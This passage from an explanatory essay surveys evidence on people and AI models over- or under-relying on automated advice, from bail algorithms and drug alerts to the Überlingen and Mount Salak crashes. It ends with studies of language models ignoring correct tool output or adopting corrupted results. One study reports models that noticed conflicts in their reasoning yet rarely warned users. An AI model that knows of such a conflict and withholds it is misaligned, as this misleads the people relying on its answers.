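A later scan can sometimes show whether a rejected flag was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had read, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan, 65.4% had a second scan on which the radiologist and the AI both found no clot, and 30.8% had one on which both found a clot.

These percentages and the paper's test statistics imply a group of only 26 patients: 17 with no clot on either reading, eight with a clot on both, and one in whom only the radiologist saw a clot.

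The radiologist may have been wrong to reject the eight flags, although some of the clots could have formed between the two scans. The 17 look more like false alarms, but those clots could also have disappeared before the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on only 36.1% of second scans, presumably because many of these patients had been treated. Patients whose flags the radiologist rejected would be less likely to have received treatment.

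More than 90% of patients with a rejected flag had no second scan within 30 days. The 26 who had one were probably those who stayed ill or got worse, so they may not resemble the rest. The selective labels problem therefore remains, and the share of all rejected flags that were correct could be well above or below 30.8%.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm they overrule

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to deal with the missing outcomes in bail decisions. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. A points-based algorithm rated each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. It recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those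 for release and 54% of those for detention.

Depending on the assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers narrowed this range in three steps.

The researchers first held the release rate constant. A judge who releases only 70% of defendants may see less misconduct than one who releases 95%, even if she is no better at judging risk. They therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores.

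Second, they estimated how often all defendants below a given score, including those whom judges had detained, would have committed misconduct if released. They could do this because the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so strict and lenient judges faced similar defendants. If a judge released almost everyone below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

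Third, they repeated the calculation at different risk scores, which gave them an estimate for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

For defendants as a whole, the line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7%, which is the rate the court could expect if it released everyone or chose whom to release by lottery. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%, so the judges as a group did slightly worse than a lottery.

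The judges' decisions increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than random selection, though the range of uncertainty is roughly 41% to 97%. The method extrapolates a line beyond some of the data, but an alternative that relied less on extrapolation still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

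### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't identify its best judges by counting overrides. It couldn't identify them by experience either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Angelova and colleagues think the difference came from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when they set bail, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The others also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. This extra caution didn't measurably reduce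 misconduct among the people they released.

By the court's legal standard, most judges relied on the algorithm too little or overruled it in the wrong cases. They may not have thought it was inaccurate. A judge might believe an algorithm is usually right and still overrule it for fear of being blamed for a release that ends badly.

Elections provide some evidence that pressure affects whether people follow algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges' opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to have changed with the election, so their acceptance rate was a poor measure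 of their trust.

### Managers who hire against a test's advice

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined a similar choice at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. The main measure of success was how long a new employee stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and several weeks of that time went to paid training.

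New employees stayed about 25% longer after firms introduced the test. But managers often made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green in the same pool went unhired. The 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's advice hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with a 6–7% shorter stay. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at workplaces with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at those one standard deviation above the average.

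Hoffman and colleagues didn't know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but some of them got a job at the same firm in a later month. Greens who were first passed over stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. When managers had hired reds first, the greens they had passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. These comparisons only partly make up for the missing outcomes, because the applicants who were hired later may have been better than those who never were.

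Another weakness is that the data record who started work but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined an offer would seem to have ignored the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. They also found no sign that the workers hired as exceptions worked faster but left sooner.

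Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. Mistaken managers may have underestimated the test or overestimated how much they had learned from an interview. Biased managers may have preferred applicants who shared their interests, even if they had no doubts about the test.

### When a retailer ignored its buyers' overrides

A company can avoid the missing-outcomes problem by carrying out some of the machine's recommendations even when its staff object. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment in which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha did this with a car-parts retailer. The retailer's tool predicted demand at each store and flagged slow-selling products for removal. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

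For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, across more than 30,000 products. Because the stores that ignored the overrides were chosen at random, the difference in profit between the two groups shows what the overrides were worth.

Buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* reports that they lowered profits on established and declining products but raised them on new ones. George Mason University puts the gain on new products at more than 23%, but those products were too small a part of the range to offset the losses.

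The likely reason is that the tool learned from past sales, and a new product has few. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the original manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore know early which parts are wearing out, and the retailer's buyers could ask them. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers did so all the time.

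The buyers had good private information about new products, but they seem to have overruled the tool on old ones too, where they had much less to add. In Lee and See's terms, the buyers' trust lacked specificity. A manager who saw only that buyers rejected more than half of the tool's advice might have told them to accept more of it on all products, which would have lost the gain on new ones.

### Drug-safety alerts

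Doctors override drug-safety alerts far more often than the judges or radiologists overrode their systems. Prescribing software raises these alerts when, for example, two drugs may interact or a patient is allergic to a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

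The studies also assessed whether the overrides were clinically appropriate, which can be done without waiting for a patient to come to harm. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied by type of alert.

| What the alert warned about | Share of overrides judged appropriate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0% to 95% |
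| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Risk to older patients | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney problems | 27% to 87.5% |

Overrides of allergy alerts were usually reasonable, but overrides of alerts about older patients were often mistakes. For drug interaction alerts, the share of reasonable overrides varied so widely that an override rate is almost meaningless until someone reviews the cases. Some of this variation is probably because reviewers applied different standards.

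*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software already screened out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to too much serotonin.

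These 158 cases are some of the clearest evidence of under-reliance in everyday use, because a reviewer judged in each case that the prescriber should have heeded the alert. They don't show how often prescribers in general wrongly override alerts, because the researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 people who overrode alerts most often. Those people may have been unusually careless or received unusually many irrelevant alerts.

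At a large teaching hospital, by contrast, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, and most of the overrides seem to have caused little concern. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The software compared prescriptions over too long a period and did not account for some patient details, such as heart-rhythm measurements. One combination of blood-thinning drugs produced almost half of all the alerts.

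A pharmacist not objecting to an override doesn't prove it was right, so the 3.2% is not directly comparable with the 31.8% that reviewers in the primary care study judged inappropriate. A doctor at that hospital who expected most alerts to be irrelevant would still have been well calibrated. But frequent false alarms can lead doctors to dismiss the few alerts that matter.

Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. In 33% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1% it was a plan to adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, about 60% of the overrides followed the advice in substance.

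Software logs can also miss real overrides. A doctor may cancel a prescription when the alert appears and enter the same one again an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counted this as an override if the prescription was re-entered within 48 hours. In an earlier study, the same team had checked only whether the order changed when the alert appeared. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of attempts to improve the response to interaction alerts, found no consistent measure of alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alerts. Hospitals that report the same override rate may therefore have different problems.

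### An accurate tool that doctors stopped opening

Sometimes people never look at a machine's advice, rather than reading it and rejecting it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support tool that combines several large language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Yet use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

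Doctors' odds of opening the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of their patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

This disuse need not involve distrust. A doctor's opinion of a tool's accuracy is unlikely to fall every afternoon and recover by the next morning. Tiredness and lack of time are more plausible explanations, as with the mill operator who leaves a good controller off because it takes too long to set up. Doctors also had about three times the odds of using SHAKED when they needed a radiology consultation, which suggests they saw some value in it and saved it for cases where they expected it to help.

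They may have been right to be selective. Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department whether or not their unit had the tool, so it didn't noticeably speed up the work. An output can also be clinically appropriate without telling an experienced doctor anything new. The 99% figure shows that the advice was good, but it doesn't measure how often the advice would have improved a decision.

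Yesil attributes the fall in use from 68% to 30% to fatigue during shifts, but fatigue can't fully explain a decline over four weeks, because hours on shift reset each day. Doctors may have tried the tool out of curiosity and found it less useful than they had hoped, or the department may have become busier. Some may have lost trust in it after a bad answer. To find out whether distrust contributed, the hospital would have to ask doctors how accurate they thought the tool was and compare their estimates with its record.

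## Accident investigations and the problem of false alarms

Air accident investigators can often find out whether the machine was right, which hospital and court records leave uncertain, because flight recorders store the warnings, the crew's words and the movements of the controls. In two well-documented accidents, the crew acted against a correct warning when they still had about half a minute to avoid a crash.

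### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late in the evening, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both had been cruising at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control, on paths that crossed at right angles.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It first announces nearby traffic and then, if the danger persists, orders the crew to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

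| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 134 | Crew notice an aircraft on the TCAS display, about 27 nautical miles away | |
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew begin to descend as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain complies |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb order, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
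| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a steeper descent |
| 13 | | Crew radio Zurich that they are making a TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders a steeper climb, and the copilot mentions it again | |

The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing, and their display showed it at their own height. But at night a pilot can't judge another aircraft's height or closing speed by eye until the last few seconds. The crew didn't know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend, and neither did the controller. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and he missed the Boeing's radio message because he was dealing with a third aircraft. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left.

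The BFU found no sign of a TCAS malfunction on either aircraft. The controller's instruction could also have prevented the collision, although he gave it too late to keep the required separation. Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before the collision, so the Tupolev would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, or even stayed level, the Boeing would have passed below it. They collided because both descended, the Boeing's crew following TCAS and the Tupolev's crew following the controller.

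TCAS was the better source to follow because it coordinated its orders to the two aircraft. It ordered the Tupolev to climb and the other aircraft to descend, but the Tupolev's crew descended too. TCAS also had a weakness, because it could reverse its orders after a crew disobeyed only once the height difference had passed 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so TCAS never reversed its orders.

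The rules were contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order but also described controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide instructed pilots to follow TCAS orders but called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flying rules, allowed pilots to use their "best judgement". The BFU named both the crew's manoeuvre and these unclear rules as causes of the accident.

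The crew certainly under-relied on TCAS, but it is less clear that they under-trusted it. The BFU suggested that the captain may have doubted the system, may have expected a great deal of controllers, or may not have known that the other aircraft would get the opposite order, but it couldn't tell which explanation was right. The pilots had learned about TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, with no simulator practice, and according to their airline they had never faced a TCAS event in flight. The controller began speaking only seven seconds before TCAS ordered the climb, and the BFU assumed that the crew would have obeyed that order if he hadn't spoken first.

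In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Pilots must now follow the system's messages immediately, even against instructions from air traffic control, according to BAZL's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss civil aviation office. A crew in the same position today would not have to decide in a few seconds which source was better informed.

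### Mount Salak, 9 May 2012

A Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta hit a steep ridge of Mount Salak at about 6,000 feet, killing all 45 people on board. Its terrain warning system compared the flight path projected up to two minutes ahead with a stored map of the ground. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (NTSC) reconstructs the final minutes from the flight recorders.

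Nearly three minutes before the impact, the captain showed the terrain display to a potential customer sitting in the cockpit. The aircraft was circling to the right and was then pointing north-east, over low ground. The captain said there was no problem with terrain, the guest agreed that it was flat, and they went on to discuss fuel consumption. Meanwhile the autopilot completed the turn to the last heading the captain had selected, almost due south, and the aircraft left the circle. The pilots apparently did not notice, and cloud probably hid the mountain.

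Thirty-eight seconds before the impact, the terrain warning system announced "Terrain ahead, pull up", followed by "Avoid terrain" six times. The second pilot asked, "What is that?" Ten seconds after the first warning, the captain switched the terrain warnings off and mentioned the database. Neither pilot spoke for the next 20 seconds. Seven seconds before the impact, another system gave a landing gear warning, which sounds when an aircraft gets close to the ground without its wheels down.

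Test pilots from Sukhoi and a Russian research institute found in a simulator that a crew could have escaped by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning, so the captain had about 14 seconds left when he silenced the system. Sukhoi had an interest in showing that its equipment worked, but the impact confirms that the warning was correct.

The captain probably understood the warning system well. He was the company's lead test pilot, and he had supervised the system's certification tests and taken part in nine of its test flights. The NTSC attributes his response to a mistaken belief about the surrounding land. The crew's chart had little terrain information, the display had looked clear two minutes earlier, and a guest who seemed to know the area had said it was flat.

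The manual told pilots to act immediately on a red warning. But it also said that pilots concerned about the alerts' reliability "may inhibit" the forward-looking function and contact the manufacturer's technical support. A pilot who suspected a database fault could read that as permission to silence the warning without climbing first.

The captain also had better ways to test his suspicion that the database was wrong. The published minimum safe altitude was 6,900 feet within 25 nautical miles of the airport's radio beacon and 13,200 feet beyond that. The aircraft was flying at about 6,000 feet, below both limits, so its altitude alone was a reason to take the warning seriously. He could also have climbed first and investigated the database afterwards, because an unnecessary climb would have done very little harm.

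Sukhoi later retrained its test pilots on terrain warnings and minimum altitudes. The air traffic service in Jakarta added Mount Salak to its radar system, which had given the controller no terrain warning because nobody had entered terrain data for the area around the mountain. The NTSC listed no action or recommendation to reword the manual's advice on inhibiting alerts.

### What accident reports leave out

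These reports are strong evidence that rejecting a correct warning can kill people. They can't show how often crews reject correct warnings, or how often rejecting a warning is a mistake, because investigators write such reports only after something has gone badly wrong.

Suppose crews dismiss 1,000 terrain warnings, of which 990 are false and 10 are true, and each dismissal of a true warning leads to a crash. The crews would be right 99% of the time, but someone who read only the accident reports would find 10 dismissals, all of them wrong, because the 990 correct dismissals caused no accidents to investigate. Dismissing the warnings might still be a terrible policy, but nobody could calculate the crews' error rate from the accident reports alone.

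Hindsight also makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that telling people how a historical episode ended made them judge that ending to have been more likely. A reader who knows there is a mountain ahead interprets the warning "Terrain ahead" differently from a captain who has just looked at a clear display. At Überlingen, the controller gave his instruction first, then repeated it with some urgency. The BFU wrote that, from the captain's point of view, it was understandable that he thought his decision was correct.

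### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance orders

Radar data avoid the selection problem because they include TCAS orders that ended harmlessly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) assessed a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. *What's Going On Up There?*, their article on the study, reports that the recordings covered nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of the orders correctly. In 58% of cases they didn't follow the order or flew in the opposite direction.

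*TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), a presentation of the results, includes pilots who climbed or descended too slowly in the "not followed" category, so 58% isn't the share of orders that pilots rejected. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet a minute who managed only 900 would probably count as not following the order, even if they were trying to obey. Some orders may also have ended before the pilot had time to respond. Compliance was markedly better when the researchers looked 12 seconds after the order, although pilots were still flying almost a third of orders incorrectly.

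Manoeuvres opposite to the order are more worrying, because they can turn a near miss into a collision. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, says they followed 34% of all orders. FlightGlobal reports a rate of 22% for orders to climb or descend. If both figures are right, opposite manoeuvres must have been more common after other orders, such as those to reduce a climb. About half of pilots told to climb or descend didn't reach the required rate, even with a generous margin for error.

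The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, but a survey did. *TCAS RA Survey* estimates that pilots don't follow about 11% of orders. The most common reason, given for 45% of these events, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In another 15%, the order ended before the pilot could respond. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a poster about what appears to be the same survey, reports 3,800 respondents from 95 countries and says that pilots did not follow 15% of orders. That may be a mistake, because in the survey, 15% of pilots who had experienced TCAS orders had been involved in at least one that wasn't followed.

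The survey's 11% is much lower than the radar study's 58%. Pilots may have forgotten or not reported some events, but many probably believed they had complied when their climb or descent was too weak. If so, much of the gap reflects poor execution rather than distrust. Relying on their own eyes, as some pilots did, is closer to under-trust, though some procedures allow it when a pilot has definitely identified the other aircraft and can see that no manoeuvre is needed. The Tupolev's crew had also seen the right aircraft, but seeing it didn't help them judge its path.

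Pilots who disobey an order rarely learn that they were wrong. Mid-air collisions are very rare, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association, so almost every ignored order ends without harm. A pilot can easily take that as proof that the order was unnecessary, even though the other crew's manoeuvre may have prevented a collision.

### The "cry wolf" effect

People may also ignore a true alarm because they have heard too many false ones. Neither accident clearly shows this, because neither report describes earlier false alarms that had taught the crew to dismiss warnings. Most of the evidence comes from experiments and other workplaces. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of anaesthesia in which health workers considered many alarms false and ignored them.

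The best-known account of the effect is the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, he warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear, such as a smaller rise in heart rate. Breznitz concluded that a false alarm wastes effort and also makes the next warning less credible.

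In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured how often people working on another task decided to respond to alarms of varying reliability. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. For example, when 75% of the alarms were true, they responded to about 75% of all alarms. Most of the other participants responded to all of the alarms or to none.

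Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, works badly unless people can tell which alarms are true. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true and someone responds to 75 at random. They will ignore about 19 true alarms and respond to about 19 false ones. If only 25 of the 100 are true and they respond to 25 at random, they will again ignore about 19 true alarms, which is three-quarters of the true ones. If missing an event is much worse than wasting a response, people should respond to every alarm in both cases.

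These participants may not have under-trusted the alarms. Their response rates suggest that they knew roughly how often the alarms were true, and their mistake was in how they used that knowledge. False alarms could cause under-trust if, for example, a hospital replaced a poor monitor with a much better one and the nurses kept treating its alarms like the old ones.

### False alarms compared with missed events

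Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means carrying on as normal when it is silent. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed events a reason to rely less.

Missing warnings played a part in both accidents. Zurich's radar system normally showed a visual warning of possible collisions, but maintenance work had disabled it that night and the controller didn't know. The BFU calculated that the warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the crash. In Jakarta, the controller's radar system also gave no warning. Neither controller dismissed a warning as a false alarm, so greater trust in their warning systems would not have helped them.

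In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) is independent of reliance (trusting its silence). If it were, a designer could accept more false alarms to miss fewer events, and users would only respond less often when the alarm sounded. In the study, 32 students performed a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults in a simulated system. Missed faults seemed to reduce only the students' reliance, but false alarms reduced both their compliance and their reliance, and hurt their overall performance more.

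One plausible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice. A person who checks a false alarm finds nothing wrong and knows the aid has failed, while a missed fault may go unnoticed. The experiment tested only 32 students on one simulated task, so it can't establish that false alarms are always worse.

### Controllers who still responded to true alerts

In a study published in 2009, Wickens and colleagues found no cry wolf effect among US air traffic controllers, although many people would have expected one. They examined 495 real alerts that warned controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres.

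Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so an unanswered alert could mean that they had already dealt with the problem.

The controllers were already watching the radar picture and could check each alert against it, which probably let them dismiss false alerts without also dismissing true ones. Students busy with a tracking task have less opportunity to check, as do doctors whose screens fill with drug warnings while they are writing a prescription. The controllers relied more on the system when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, which fits this explanation.

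A model by Lebiere and colleagues suggests how experience could produce either result. In the model, a person judges an aid by recalling similar occasions, giving most weight to recent and frequent ones. If every alarm looks alike, each false one lowers the person's expectations of the next. If false alarms have recognisable features, they mainly affect how the person responds to other alarms with those features. The model's estimates of an aid's reliability were close to people's ratings in a visual search task, but the researchers did not test it on air traffic controllers.

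The 2009 study compared existing centres and did not assign false-alarm rates at random, so differences in staff or traffic could have hidden a small effect. More than half of the alerts in the study were true, and controllers might respond differently to a system whose alerts were 95% false, because checking them would take more time and rarely turn up a real conflict.

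## Tests of AI models that use tools and advisers

Language models now often receive output from automated systems, as the human users did in the earlier studies. To answer a question, a model may run a program, search the web or get a summary from a second model, and it may or may not use the result. Like a person, it can rely on the result too little or too much. Researchers can measure both errors more easily in a model because they can give it the same question many times, with and without the tool, and read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

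### Correct calculations that models ignored

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models that solve maths problems by alternating between reasoning in words and writing short Python programs. Separate software runs each program and adds its output to the text before the model continues. One problem asked for the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The program correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and gave 18 as its answer. Trying x = 4, where the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17, would have shown that 18 was too large.

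To measure how often this happened, the researchers had a language model sort more than 32,000 solutions by whether the reasoning contradicted the program's output and, if so, which of the two the final answer followed. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a contradiction. In more than half of the contradictions, the final answer followed the reasoning. They also counted the wrong answers in which the program's output had been correct, a failure they call "Tool Ignored". It made up at least 15% of errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

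That figure is a share of errors, so it has the same weakness as accident reports. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong, and in 15 of those it ignores a correct output from the program. If the program's output was correct on 800 problems, the model ignored fewer than 2% of the correct outputs. The instructions may also have encouraged some of the rejections. The prompt for one family of models, SimpleTIR, described the program's output as "only auxiliary" and told the model it could choose whether to believe it.

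### A remedy based on confidence in the code

A Python interpreter almost never miscalculates, so when its output is wrong, the model has usually written the wrong program. Xu and colleagues' remedy therefore estimates the model's confidence in its code, in three steps.

First, monitoring software watches the text as the model writes it and pauses the model when a program's output is about to appear. Second, the software scores the program. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. The software takes the highest probability at each of the program's *n* positions and calculates their geometric mean:

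*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The geometric mean is sensitive to a few low values. If a program has 95 tokens at 0.99 and five at 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.966 but the geometric mean is 0.957.

Third, the software compares the score with a threshold of 0.96. If the score is at or above the threshold, the software adds a first-person sentence to the model's reasoning that expresses great confidence in the code and tells the model to believe the result. If the score is lower, as in the example, the added sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or rethinking the approach.

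Average accuracy across five sets of maths problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points in the eight models tested. Much of the largest gain, from 61.7% to 69.2%, came from two short competition tests. That model improved by about 13 points on each of them and by an average of 3.8 points on the other three sets.

When the researchers set the threshold so low that the models always got the message to believe the tool's result, accuracy fell well below its best, so the remedy did more than make the models trust their tools. Results were similar for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98.

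Xu and colleagues tested only small, open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the models' one tool was a code runner. They did not test the remedy with search engines, and their results can't show how often the largest current models ignore a correct calculation.

### Models that accepted corrupted results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether models trust tools too much. They gave 14 models a tool and secretly altered its output. In the search task, they rewrote web results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In the summary task, a second model's summary of a document contained one false claim. In the arithmetic task, they multiplied or divided the code runner's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its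 sign half the time.

| Tool | False results that the model adopted | The same, where the model had been right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is better evidence of over-reliance, because those models had answered correctly on their own. It can be sensible to prefer a search result to memory when the fact may have changed, but the identity of the first animal to orbit the Earth can't change. All 14 models correctly named Laika from memory, and several still switched to Albert II after seeing the altered results. Models also adopted completely unrelated answers from searches 12.6% of the time, for example when a result gave "11" as the German chancellor.

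Four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did better, but each still adopted roughly half of the false results on a subset of the search questions. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted 33% to 40% of the false results.

Like people, the models often expressed doubt about a result but used it anyway. When two Qwen models adopted a corrupted calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and included the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yet across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that used false results warned the user.

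Six models adopted 40.2% of corrupted calculations when they came from a code-running tool, but 1.8% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. The two situations differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to call, so this doesn't prove that the word "tool" caused the difference.

Xu and colleagues' remedy would probably not have helped here, because a model can be very sure of a correct one-line program, and the remedy would then lead it to believe the corrupted output.

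### When deferring to a tool is sensible

More capable models may defer more to their tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models to sort research papers into 40 subjects with help from a graph neural network, a program that had learned to predict a paper's subject from its text and citations. Agreement with the network rose from 60% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% for the one with 3 billion and 98% for the one with 7 billion.

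Wang and Vemuri call the larger models "parrots" for copying the network's answers, but copying was a good policy because the network was more accurate. They divided the papers into three groups by how often linked papers shared a subject. The 7-billion-parameter model alone was right on 16%, 20% and 42% of papers in the three groups, and the network was right on 30%, 44% and 71%.

The researchers estimated that deference lowered the model's score by 12 to 22 points compared with an ideal selector. For each paper, the selector could choose among the answers of three versions of the model: one with the network, one with no tool and one that could look up the subjects of linked papers. The third version beat the network, 81% to 71%, in the group where linked papers mostly shared a subject. The version with the network couldn't use that lookup, however, so it didn't pass up a better tool. Even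 with four signals available at the time of the decision, the researchers could recover only about a sixth to a third of the possible gain.

Their complaint that the 7-billion-parameter model checked too little is fairer. The model could request a score that flagged the network's likely errors, but in 83% of cases it called the tool only once.

Two models from other developers deferred less and did worse. Mistral-7B agreed with the network on 53% of papers and was right on 32%, while OLMo-2-7B agreed on 60% and was right on 36%. Each would have been right on 49% if it had always copied the network. The study includes a warning about blind deference, but these two models lost accuracy by relying on the network too little.

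Models sometimes defer to a tool when they would do better without it. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), small open models saw a series of risk readings and a tool's forecast, which was based on the same readings and was always wrong. The models predicted the outcome very accurately from the readings alone. When the readings came first in the prompt, however, Qwen3 and Gemma models often followed the forecast nearly every time. Their accuracy rose substantially when the readings came last, although the evidence was the same.

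### Both errors in the same model

A model that accepts too many wrong results can also reject too many correct ones. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in seven models. Each model judged whether claims were true, first from memory and then with a document. If its first answer was wrong, the document contained accurate evidence; if it was right, the document contained false evidence written by GPT-4o. The percentages below are calculated from the study's before-and-after results.

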